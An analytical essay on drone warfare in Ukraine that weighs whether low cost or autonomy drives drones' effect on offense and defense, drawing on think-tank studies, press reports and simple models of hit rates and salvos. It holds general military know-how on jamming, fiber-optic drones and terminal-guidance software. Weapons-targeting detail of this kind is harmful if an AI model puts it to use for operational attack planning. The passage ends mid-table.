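# Does autonomy or low cost drive the effect of drones on offense and defense?

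## The swarms that were predicted and the piloted drones that came

A drone is a vehicle with no crew aboard, usually an aircraft but sometimes a boat or ground vehicle. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have flown drones in very large numbers to watch the front, direct artillery, crash into vehicles and soldiers, and strike cities far behind the lines. Many analysts believe that drones have changed how hard it is to attack or to defend, but they disagree about why. Some point to low prices, which let an army buy drones by the thousand and accept losing most of them. Others point to autonomy, the share of a drone's task (navigating, homing, choosing a target, coordinating with other drones) that it performs without a human. Many forecasts made before 2022 emphasized autonomy, usually in the form of swarms.

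The offense-defense balance is the amount an attacker must spend, relative to the defender, to reach a given degree of success. Suppose a defender spends $1 million protecting a supply road, and an attacker needs 100 hits on trucks to close it. Each of the attacker's drones costs $1,000, and the hit rate, the share of launched drones that strike their intended target, is 20 percent. The attacker must launch 500 drones for $500,000, so the ratio is 0.5. If the price of a drone falls to $500, the ratio falls to 0.25. If the price stays at $1,000 but better onboard software doubles the hit rate to 40 percent, the attacker needs only 250 drones and the ratio is again 0.25. Someone who saw only the closed road could not tell whether the drones had become cheaper or more accurate. Defenders also fly drones, and the ratio rises when those drones stop an advancing column cheaply.

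### The steps of autonomy

| Step | What the drone does alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Keeps itself stable in the air | Steers the flight and picks the target |
| Preprogrammed flight | Follows a route to set coordinates | Chooses the coordinates before launch |
| Terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch of flight | Flies it to the area and picks the target |
| Self-targeting | Selects a target from categories it has learned to recognize | Chooses the area and the categories |
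| True swarm | Shares information and divides tasks with other drones, with no leader or central controller | Sets the mission |

The typical remotely piloted weapon in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, cheap craft that a pilot steers using video from its camera, usually into the target. It is vulnerable to jamming, radio noise that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot or blocks satellite navigation. Fiber-optic drones avoid jamming by trailing a thin control cable.

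In their basic form, the Shahed-type long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities already fly a preprogrammed route without a pilot. The technique is old and cheap. In *The Future of Warfare*, T.X. Hammes (2014) described a hobbyist who sent a GPS-guided model airplane of balsa and plywood from Newfoundland to Ireland in 2003, a 26-hour flight on less than a gallon of fuel. A preprogrammed drone can hit a building but cannot find a truck that has moved since launch, so the argument about autonomy concerns the later steps.

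### What analysts expected

The early forecasts began from a complaint that American weapons were growing so expensive that the armed forces could afford fewer each year. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed larger numbers of cheaper weapons instead. *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm* (Scharre, 2014) argued that groups of cooperating robots would bring more mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to the battlefield.

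Drones do not need to be intelligent to overwhelm a defense by numbers. A robot with no one aboard can take risks, so its makers can leave out costly protection and build many. In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, Scharre (2015) pointed out that most defenses can handle only so many threats at once: a missile battery runs out of missiles, a gun points one way at a time, and a laser needs several seconds for each target. If there are enough attackers, some get through.

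Scharre (2015) nonetheless thought numbers were not enough, writing in *Unleash the Swarm* that "a deluge is not a swarm." If each robot needed its own remote operator, a large force would need too many people and would react slowly, so one person had to be able to give many robots a mission and leave the details to them. Cooperation would also let a swarm attack from several directions at once, repair its communications network as it lost members, or pool its sensors to identify a target. A swarm could also defend by hunting another swarm. The effect Scharre predicted therefore depended on both numbers and autonomy.

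Hammes, a retired US Marine and a research fellow at the National Defense University, shifted his emphasis from low cost toward autonomy. In 2014 he wrote mainly about cost. Researchers in England had printed a prototype drone for about $9, and a country could buy 17,500 underwater gliders at $100,000 each for the price of one Virginia-class submarine. He thought reliability hardly mattered, because half of a large enough group might still overwhelm an advanced defense. Two years later Hammes (2016), in *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, still expected cheap drones but argued that autonomy was what made them a threat. A drone that needed only its target's signature would be immune to jamming, and an army that didn't need operators could launch very large numbers. This forecast also depended on both low cost and autonomy, but it required less advanced software than Scharre's, because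 thousands of drones could fulfill it by finding their own targets without communicating with each other.

Hammes also said that such drones might make defense dominant, as it was between 1863 and 1917, when an enemy could cheaply kill anyone in range who moved above ground, and armies dug trenches.

The best-known version of the prediction is the film "Slaughterbots", which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in November 2017 (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). In the film, a fictional executive shows off a tiny quadcopter that recognizes a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use the product on members of Congress and on students. Russell (2022) set out the reasoning he had given diplomats in a 2015 talk. He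 argued that a shipping container could hold a million such weapons and that, since none of them needs supervision, someone could release them all at once. They would then be, in his words, "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

Here the effect depends on autonomy. Low cost makes a million drones affordable, but in Russell's account, removing the operators removes the limit on how many can be used. He made a version of this claim that later events could test in a 2017 interview with Lucien Crowder for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saying that anyone using a few dozen drones may as well pilot them, but anyone who wants tens of thousands has to make them autonomous. Scharre, despite his interest in swarms, dismissed the film as science fiction in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017).

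Zachary Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that the net effect of autonomy on offense and defense depends on which uses matter most, because militaries can add it to almost any weapon. Attackers could overwhelm air defenses with cheap drones, and governments might start wars more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk. Defenders could put the same software into their air defenses. They can also alter the terrain in which an attacker's machine vision has to work. Machine vision is fragile, and software that recognizes a tank on a sunny day may miss it in fog or behind a tree. Defensive weapons need not move, so they may cost less, and defenders could then afford more of them. Kallenborn studies autonomy as the cause and treats price as one of several conditions that determine which side it favors. His argument is hard to refute because it commits to so little, but it separates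 how large the effect is from whom it favors, two questions that the other forecasts conflated.

### What the war brought

Two years into the war, CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) found that people still piloted most Russian and Ukrainian drones and that no broad network connected the drones. Both armies used "stacks" rather than swarms, in which several drones with different jobs, each with its own operator, supported one another. The operators coordinated through battle-management software, ordinary military communications or commercial apps. For instance, a Russian surveillance drone would find a howitzer and a separate attack drone would destroy it. Both armies claimed to use artificial intelligence to improve aim, but CNAS judged that they probably used it little.

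The FPV drone was far from what had been forecast. It reached about six times as far as the most advanced antitank weapon and cost very little, but it was harder to use, since a modern antitank missile guides itself after launch and an FPV drone needs a trained and very skilled pilot. When jamming brought drones down, both armies mostly bought more instead of paying to harden them. CNAS thought the drones differed from older weapons mainly in being cheap and plentiful. Its study relied on press reports, think-tank work, interviews with officials and experts, and videos posted by the combatants. Nearly all the videos showed successes, which makes them useless for estimating a hit rate but matters much less for establishing that people were steering the drones.

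Russell's threshold failed because a piloted drone is expendable and its pilot usually survives to fly more. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Robert Tollast put Ukraine's training output at 5,000 people in the previous year and called it small. If 5,000 pilots each flew two one-way drones a day, they would use up more than 3.6 million in a year. The need for pilots limits the number of drones in the air at once, which was the danger in the film, much more than the number an army can use up over a campaign.

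Hammes was closer to right about how drones would affect defense than about why. CNAS found that drones over the front had made it harder to concentrate troops, achieve surprise and attack, though attacks remained possible after long bombardment. Cheap, piloted surveillance drones were enough to produce some of the paralysis that Hammes had expected from drones that hunted on their own. This counts against the view that autonomy was necessary, but it doesn't show how much further autonomy would add. CNAS allowed that more autonomous and better-connected drones might yet transform warfare.

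The point about personnel also still holds. RUSI notes that every operator relies on drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it has a strong reason to want more drones per person.

### How far swarms have come

Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American software firm, has taken this furthest in public. Vlad Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarized a *Wall Street Journal* account of how its system works. An operator marks a search area and authorizes an attack once the drones locate the target. One drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route, and the others choose when to release their bombs. If a battery runs low, the group adjusts. The software cuts the team from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator.

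One officer told the newspaper that his unit had used the system more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight together, tests had used up to 25, and the company was preparing a test with 100. Cherevko reports that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. A possible reason is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of drones. If every drone reports to every other, three drones form 3 pairs, eight form 28, 25 form 300 and 100 form 4,950. The drones also cost more than ordinary ones, which reduces the advantage of using many of them.

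It is unclear how much Swarmer's software has been used in combat. The company's founder gave a far larger figure, over 70,000 operations, in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, published the same month. The smaller figure is a single unit's count and the larger a company total, so both may be right, but the total does not separate cooperative strikes from simpler uses of the software. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Olena Kryzhanivska, 2025) noted that some specialist outlets described the technology as in testing and others as in regular use.

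Officials were cautious about swarms in 2026. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defense ministry's Defense AI Center, said they were "currently in the testing phase", according to Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, and a deputy commander-in-chief thought mass deployment was possible "in the coming years". Swarmer's American chief executive described two ways of using its software. In one, the software brings several drones to an area and human pilots take over for the attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. People choose the targets in both cases, so Swarmer's drones have some of the coordination on the last step of the ladder but not the self-targeting on the step before it.

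RUSI concluded that armies had demonstrated swarms in live-fire trials but had not used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Tollast calls the current technology "single operator, multi-platform", and it has advanced considerably. A 2007 study predicted that one controller could never reliably handle more than five vehicles, but one can now handle 100. Tollast warns against treating the lack of swarms in Ukraine as proof that they have no value.

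The large Russian raids support him on this. Journalists routinely call them swarms, which Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) describes as a misuse of the word. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, explains the difference in Tamara Rozouvan's *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (2026). The Russians launch hundreds of drones together, but after 200 kilometers the drones do not arrive together, which gives the defenders time to react. Saturation depends on simultaneous arrival, so an uncoordinated raid loses part of the effect that Scharre expected from mass.

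Whether drone swarms exist depends on the definition. If a swarm is any large group of drones, Ukraine faces one about every week. If it is several drones under one operator, the US Naval Postgraduate School had one of 50 drones in 2015. Pavlenko requires software that coordinates a strike by several drones without an operator, and says that such software exists but has yet to prove itself in combat. In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, Emma Bates and Quick (2025) define a swarm most strictly, as a distributed system with no leader drone, no central controller and no single point of failure, and report that they had seen no evidence of one anywhere.

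Bates and Quick illustrate the test with two forces of 500 drones. On the Blue side, one person directs all 500 in scripted formations, and each drone attacks whatever enemy is near. The Red drones share a picture of the battle over short-range links, assign one attacker to each target and continue when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Bates and Quick argue that better AI in each Blue drone would not close the gap, because the drones would still have no reliable way to agree on what is happening. Bates runs a start-up that licenses distributed-systems software to the military, so a definition that requires such software suits her business. Swarmer, which listed on the Nasdaq in 2026, has the opposite incentive.

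The strict definition still matters for the offense-defense balance because the enemy can disable a group that depends on one control station by jamming or destroying that station, but cannot disable a distributed group this way. The Blue arrangement, the kind now spreading, is good enough for saving personnel. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), published on November 6, described a system already delivering cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, the software plots routes that avoid collisions, and the drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Four days later, LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026), a Ukrainian article on why drones are learning to work together, still described swarming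 as the next step.

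## The case that low cost and mass production matter most

Erik Davis, a US Army colonel with a career in special operations, states this view most directly. Armies have had precise weapons for decades, and he argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) that with drones "the driving difference is cheap." He attributes the low cost to cheaper components. A GPS receiver costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980, and cameras, data storage and processors have also become far cheaper. In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal, because people found new uses for cheaper power. Davis similarly expects armies to find more uses for drones as the price falls, and to buy more in total.

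### Why massed troops get killed

Davis uses two mathematical models to work out how this affects an army. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, developed the first around the time of the First World War for weapons that fire more or less continuously, such as machine guns. When soldiers can aim at individual enemies, the strength of a force grows with the square of its numbers, so an army gains by concentrating its soldiers. If both sides shoot equally well, a force of A soldiers that destroys a smaller force of B has √(A² − B²) survivors. Suppose 100 soldiers fight 100 opponents who have split into two groups of 50. If the 100 fight one group at a time, they have 87 soldiers left after beating the first and 71 after beating the second.

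Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, found that missiles break this rule. Ships fire them in salvos, each missile does concentrated damage, and the defenders can shoot some of them down. In its simplest form, his equation is:

ships lost = (well-aimed missiles − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

Suppose ten ships sail together, each able to intercept two missiles and each disabled by two hits. They can stop a salvo of 20 missiles, but if 40 are fired, 20 get through and can disable all ten ships, possibly before they have fired a shot. A few small boats could carry 40 missiles, so a weaker fleet can destroy a stronger one if it fires first. Hughes favored dispersion because concentrating a fleet exposes all of it to one such salvo.

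Davis counts drones as salvo weapons and concludes that Hughes's and Lanchester's models apply to different parts of the battlefield. Hughes's model applies at long range, where drones can reach troops who cannot yet shoot back and a large formation attracts more drones than it can stop. Lanchester's model applies again close to the objective, where attackers need numbers once they have suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors. Attackers therefore have to spread out, gather briefly to take a position, and scatter before the drones return. Defenders have the same problem because they also need numbers to hold ground. Because massed troops get killed whichever side they are on, Davis thinks the debate about offense and defense misses the real change.

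The models do not show that price is the cause. In Hughes's equation, the result depends on how many accurate weapons arrive together and how many the defenders can stop. Low prices raise the first number, but so does better guidance. Piloted drones also fit the equation badly, because they often arrive one at a time. In one of Davis's examples, a single pilot gets six attempts at an approaching tank before the tank is close enough to fire back. If the tank's defenses can stop one drone and then reload, they can stop all six drones arriving one at a time, but five will get through if all six arrive together. A low price lets an army buy the six drones, but making them arrive together requires more pilots or coordinating software.

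Davis also argues that an army can build more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, an American guided antitank missile, so even if only one drone in ten hits, the same money buys 13 times the effect. This figure (130 × 0.1 = 13) assumes that every Javelin hits, which favors the missile, and that a drone hit does as much damage as a Javelin hit, which favors the drone. If destroying a tank took five drone hits, the advantage would shrink from 13 to 2.6.

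Davis's figure of one in ten may be too pessimistic. According to *Game of drones*, a 2025 commentary from OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, mainly because of armor and jamming. The other 20 to 40 percent succeed, though many of those targets are easier to destroy than a tank.

### Precise mass and the race to produce

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, uses the term precise mass for large numbers of cheap weapons that are each accurate enough to hit a chosen target. Artillery has long given armies large numbers of cheap shots, but most of them miss. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn name precise mass as a key driver of Ukraine's gains in 2026.

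Supporters of low cost often cite precise mass, but the idea is partly about autonomy, because something has to make the weapons precise. Horowitz and colleagues credit AI, along with techniques such as 3D printing, with making drones cheaper, and consider AI or autonomy vital where jamming cuts the link to the pilot. One of their examples is Ukraine's TFL-1, which can carry on without its data link after a human has chosen the target. The claim is about large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons, and it would hold whether pilots or software made them accurate.

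Vitaliy Goncharuk puts production first even though he once chaired Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee. He told The Strategist in *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) that innovation was not decisive and that "the real competition today is in scaling". The pace of the war supports his view. In 2022 a new battlefield technology stayed in service for about seven months before something replaced it, but by early 2025 it lasted only four to six weeks. When an invention gives an advantage for only a month, the army that can build more of the current version gains the most. By September 2025, Ukrainian intelligence believed that Russia could build up to 2,700 Shahed attack drones a month.

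However, Goncharuk was explaining how one army gets ahead of the other, not how drones change the offense-defense balance. If both armies adopt an invention, neither gets ahead, but the invention may still make attacking harder for both.

### Output and losses

In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. OSW puts output at 2.2 million in 2024. Estimates for 2025 differ. Horowitz and colleagues give about 4 million drones of all kinds, while Molloy gives 4.5 million FPV drones alone. OSW expected a total of more than 4.5 million, including just over 2 million FPVs.

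Estimates for 2026 vary more widely. In January a deputy defense minister announced a plan for more than 7 million drones (RBC-Ukraine, *Millions of drones a year*, 2026). By the middle of the year Horowitz and colleagues expected 5 to 6 million. In July President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Ukraine keeps most of its arms purchases secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell which figure is right, but even 5 million would be a thousand times the 2022 figure.

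Ukraine's drone purchases have grown too. *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reported that the value of contracts in the first half of 2026 was double that of a year earlier, with FPVs the largest share. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported that by October the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many.

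European money pays for part of this. In May European Pravda (2026) reported that the first purchase under a European Union loan would be 2.8 million Ukrainian drones for €5.9 billion, or about €2,100 each. That is several times the price of a basic FPV, so the order is not just for the cheapest drones. The loan provides €30 billion for Ukraine's military in 2026, which also has to cover ammunition, missiles and air defense. Russia is also expanding its drone use. The EU's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, warned in November that Russia plans to use 20 million drones in 2027 (Билык, 2026, *20 миллионов дронов*).

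These figures show the armies' demand for drones, but casualty figures come closer to measuring the drones' effect. OSW attributes 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones, Molloy attributes about 80 percent of all battlefield casualties to them, and Horowitz and colleagues attribute to them 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the zone nearest the front.

Drones became the leading cause of casualties when they had very little autonomy, which is strong evidence that autonomy was not necessary for a large effect. According to data cited in 2024 by CEPA, a Washington think tank, FPV drones caused 90 percent of the wounds treated near the front in areas such as Chasiv Yar. At that time only a "small yet growing number" of Ukraine's FPVs could lock on to a target. CNAS found that year that people still piloted most drones, and in late 2025 OSW judged that AI guidance needed more work before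 wide use.

Drones' share of casualties is weaker evidence that low cost was the reason. A weapon's share also rises when other weapons run short, and Ukraine has at times lacked artillery shells. The share does not measure how many drones it took to cause each casualty.

### How often cheap drones fail

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept count of what happened to its drones. He reported the results in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). The last row below is what remains after subtracting his figures, assuming they don't overlap.

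| Outcome of a sortie | Share |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target, but the warhead failed | about 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | about 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Missed, crashed, ran out of battery or failed in another way | about 10% |

The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. The table also leaves out the quarter of drones that could not take off because of a fault.

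Many of the problems Jajcay names result from building the drones cheaply. Assembly lines used parts from dubious suppliers. The drones sent unencrypted analog signals on a handful of frequencies, so a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. They had no compass or satellite navigation, and few could see at night, though winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours. The basic design came from racing drones, which are agile but unstable, and a pilot could need months to become highly proficient. The radio link also faded near the ground, as the pilot was trying to hit a target.

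Jajcay's main complaint is that other weapons could have done most of what the drones did. The vast majority of sorties went against targets that a mortar or a reusable bomb-dropping drone had already hit. (This is another reason for caution about casualty shares, since two weapons may be credited with the same casualty.) A sortie cost about $500, so at a 43 percent hit rate each hit cost about $1,160. The same money would buy more than 11 mortar shells at under $100 each. Jajcay gives no hit rate for mortars, but if more than one shell in 11 hits its target, the mortar is cheaper per hit. He recommends that NATO armies buy mortars for most tasks and more expensive guided drones for the few that need precision.

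Davis replies to this kind of objection that it matters little if a cheap drone misses, because another is on its way. Jajcay's numbers support this reply when drones are compared with the Javelin, since at a 43 percent hit rate, 130 drones would score about 56 hits instead of 13. The reply is much weaker when drones are compared with mortars, at least for targets within a mortar's range, and Jajcay could not remember his team striking any beyond it. His figures come from one team on one part of the front, and a unit short of shells or hunting moving vehicles would have more reason to use drones.

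Sending more drones also helps only if they fail for separate reasons. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of hitting, ten drones have a 65 percent chance of at least one hit. But Jajcay found that FPV flights became "effectively impossible" when jammers were on. The tenth drone then fails for the same reason as the first, so buying more of the same drone doesn't help.

### The fiber-optic drone

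The fiber-optic drone is the best evidence for this case because it overcomes jamming without any AI. It carries a spool of glass fiber about as thin as a human hair, which unwinds as the drone flies. Pulses of light in the fiber carry the camera's picture to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone. Since the link uses no radio, jammers can't block it. The pilot also keeps a clear picture when the drone is behind a hill or inside a basement, where a radio signal would fade. The drone can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle.

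The cable that provides these advantages also limits the drone's range, payload and maneuverability. The drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and a longer cable needs a heavier spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometers in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. The pilot cannot easily circle a target or double back because the cable may tangle. The cable also snags on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. Several pilots Jajcay spoke to resisted using these drones.

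In 2025, Jajcay reported that a drone with 10 kilometers of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one. If the two differ only in their resistance to jamming, the cable drone costs less per hit when jamming brings down more than half of the radio drones. At the 31 percent that Jajcay's team lost, a hit costs about $1,160 with a radio drone and $1,600 with a cable drone. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75 percent of all drones in 2024. At that rate, a hit with a radio drone would cost about $3,200, twice as much as with a cable drone. The calculation leaves out snagged cables, which would favor radio drones, and the missions that a radio team must turn down because it expects jamming, which would favor cable drones.

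Russia and Ukraine came close to testing fiber-optic cable against AI, and cable, the simpler solution, was ready sooner. OSW reports that Ukraine had fiber-optic drones in 2023 but dropped them to develop drones with AI. Russia chose cable, and its mass use of fiber-optic drones from early 2025 was one of its key advantages in pushing Ukrainian forces out of Kursk. Elite Russian units flew many of these drones, so the cable was not the only reason for their success. Ukraine then returned to the technology, and its army received its first deliveries in April 2025.

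Mass production made the wide use of fiber-optic drones possible. One manufacturer told Molloy that it had built a fiber-optic drone in 2022, when 500 meters of cable cost $1,000, and that production of the fiber grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025. Relying on cheap fiber also means depending on China, which OSW estimates supplies about 90 percent of what is available.

By September 2026, fiber-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The share may be lower in the rest of Ukraine's forces. Still, a large force had switched mostly to cable-guided drones while terminal guidance, the main software countermeasure to jamming, was already available.

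The switch to fiber-optic cable is clearer evidence against the need for autonomy than for the importance of the lowest price. Units accepted drones that were more expensive, less agile and able to carry less because they were more likely to reach their targets. Cable-guided drones can also use AI, since a computer on the ground can analyze the video sent over the fiber. And cable doesn't reduce the number of pilots an army needs.

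## The case that autonomy matters most

Supporters of autonomy point out that an army can buy more drones and still be limited by jamming, which cuts the link a radio-controlled drone needs, and by a shortage of trained pilots. Software that flies part of the mission could ease both limits.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk makes an especially bold claim for autonomy in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), saying that a large technical lead "can make you 10,000 times more effective." He has a financial interest in this claim because he runs The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, Ukrainian companies that sell AI-guided drones. Better aim alone could not produce that gain, since a drone that hits 20 percent of the time can become at most five times as accurate. Most of the gain would have to come from letting one person launch thousands of drones.

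Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) argue in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* that jamming pushes armies toward autonomy. (David Petraeus is a retired US general and former CIA director.) Ukrainian crews routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes, so success depends on what the onboard software does next. Petraeus and Flanagan expect machines to eventually fight in coordinated formations, moving too fast for an enemy that waits for human approval. They think the side with the best methods of command will beat the side with the most drones, though they say twice that the winner will also need plenty of drones.

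One of Petraeus and Flanagan's examples weakens the case for autonomy. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using ground robots and drones but no infantry. People controlled the machines remotely, and Petraeus and Flanagan report that careful planning and disciplined communications prevented any losses to jamming. Remote control can therefore survive jamming, at least in one well-prepared attack.

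The need for autonomy is clearer at long range. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a belt of jammers about 60 kilometers wide along the Russian border. Some Ukrainian drones cross it by using software that compares the camera's view with stored maps instead of navigating by satellite. A fiber-optic cable cannot reach that far, and sending more drones that depend on GPS would mostly mean losing more of them. Even so, the Lyutyi drone, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, flies only some of its route alone, and an operator mostly steers the final approach.

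The argument about pilots is strongest for Ukraine, the side with fewer soldiers. Learning to fly an FPV drone well can take months, but CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day. Software can also let one person direct several drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a raid in which Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, had a single operator direct five bomber drones.

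### How terminal guidance works

The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and selects it. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone toward it without further commands, so the attack continues if the link to the pilot drops. In the demonstration NPR watched, the pilot locked on to a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The software flies the last 100 to 1,000 meters, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

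Autonomy over the last few hundred meters of flight matters because jammers often cover that distance. CSIS found that Russian forces often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 meters. A drone that locks on from 500 meters can cross that zone without its pilot. The radio signal also fades near the ground, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle hard to hit manually. Terminal guidance avoids both problems. It helps less against large jammers that cover a whole area, because the link may fail before the pilot has found a target to select.

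The software depends on what the camera can see. Fog or darkness can prevent a lock, and trees or smoke can break one. If the pilot has lost the link by then, he cannot select the target again. Decoys can also attract the drone, although CSIS reports that recognition software can identify some decoys and camouflage that fool people. Developers have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. The software's aim is also approximate, so the drone will probably reach a tank but may miss the weakest part of its armor and disable the tank without destroying it.

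### Hit rates with and without guidance

According to CSIS, guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a crew could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These numbers come from interviews, in which several people from different military organizations and companies agreed on them, rather than from a trial that flew the same drones with and without guidance under the same jamming. Units may have saved their guided drones for clear weather, easy targets or their best crews, and any of these would raise the hit rate even if the software made no difference.

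Bondar once worked in Ukraine's defense ministry, but she does not seem to have set out to promote the technology. She told Scott Nover of GZERO Media that she wrote the study partly because soldiers had told her that press accounts of AI warfare were far ahead of reality.

By her figures, FPV missions without guidance usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent, a range that includes the 43 percent Jajcay recorded. Guidance would produce 1.4 to 2.7 times as many hits as those skilled pilots get. Much of the reported improvement may therefore come from making an average pilot as good as an excellent one, which supports the argument about scarce pilots at least as much as the one about jamming.

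Losses before lock-on also limit the higher figure. If jamming and faults bring down a third of all drones before they can lock on to a target, the overall hit rate cannot exceed 67 percent, however good the software is. A rate of 80 percent is possible only if at least 80 percent of the drones get close enough to lock on, or if the people counting leave out the rest.

Later figures do not settle the matter. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that The Fourth Law's guidance module raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, based on "preliminary brigade-level data". CSIS also interviewed Azhnyuk, so its figures and DroneXL's may not be independent. DroneXL also cites a *New York Times* estimate that jamming makes roughly 90 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones crash before they reach their targets. If that were true everywhere, the hit rate without guidance could be at most about 10 percent,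 not 20. The two estimates probably describe different places or periods, which is a reason not to treat either as a general baseline.

In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Pavlov and Hunder (2025) quote a Ukrainian pilot who had struck what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometers away. He said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without guidance. His account suggests that guidance makes some otherwise impossible strikes possible, but it doesn't show how many. People in the industry told the reporters that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions.

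### How widely Ukraine uses it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it ordered that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

Breaking Defense estimated that reaching this goal would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That is too high unless the number of drones also grows several times over. If half of a fixed number of drones become four times as likely to hit, total hits rise to 2.5 times their previous level.

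Pavlov and Hunder reported that by November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones. In March 2026 Petraeus and Flanagan still counted drones with AI-assisted targeting "in the thousands among millions". By October dozens of military units were using The Fourth Law's guided drone, according to NPR. Guidance has spread to many units, but none of these sources gives the share of all drones that had it in 2026. In the National Guard, fiber-optic drones had reached 70 percent by September, so radio-controlled drones with guidance could make up at most 30 percent.

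Price does not explain why the module isn't on every drone. CSIS puts it at $50 to $100, and DroneXL at about $70. At $100 each, equipping 4 million drones would cost $400 million, or 5% of the $8 billion in drone contracts that Ukraine signed in the first half of 2026. Installation may be a bigger obstacle. CSIS describes one kit that engineers had to adjust for each new type of drone, which took several weeks to a month.

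### When pilots are the limit

An illustrative example shows when autonomy adds more than numbers do. Suppose that each sortie uses up one drone:

strikes = the smaller of (drones available, sorties crews can fly) × hit rate

| Case | Drones | Possible sorties | Hit rate | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of drones | 10,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
| Twice the drones | 20,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
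| Twice the hit rate | 10,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 2,400 |
| Few drones | 3,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 600 |
| Few drones, then twice as many | 6,000 | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |
| Few drones, twice the hit rate | 3,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 1,200 |

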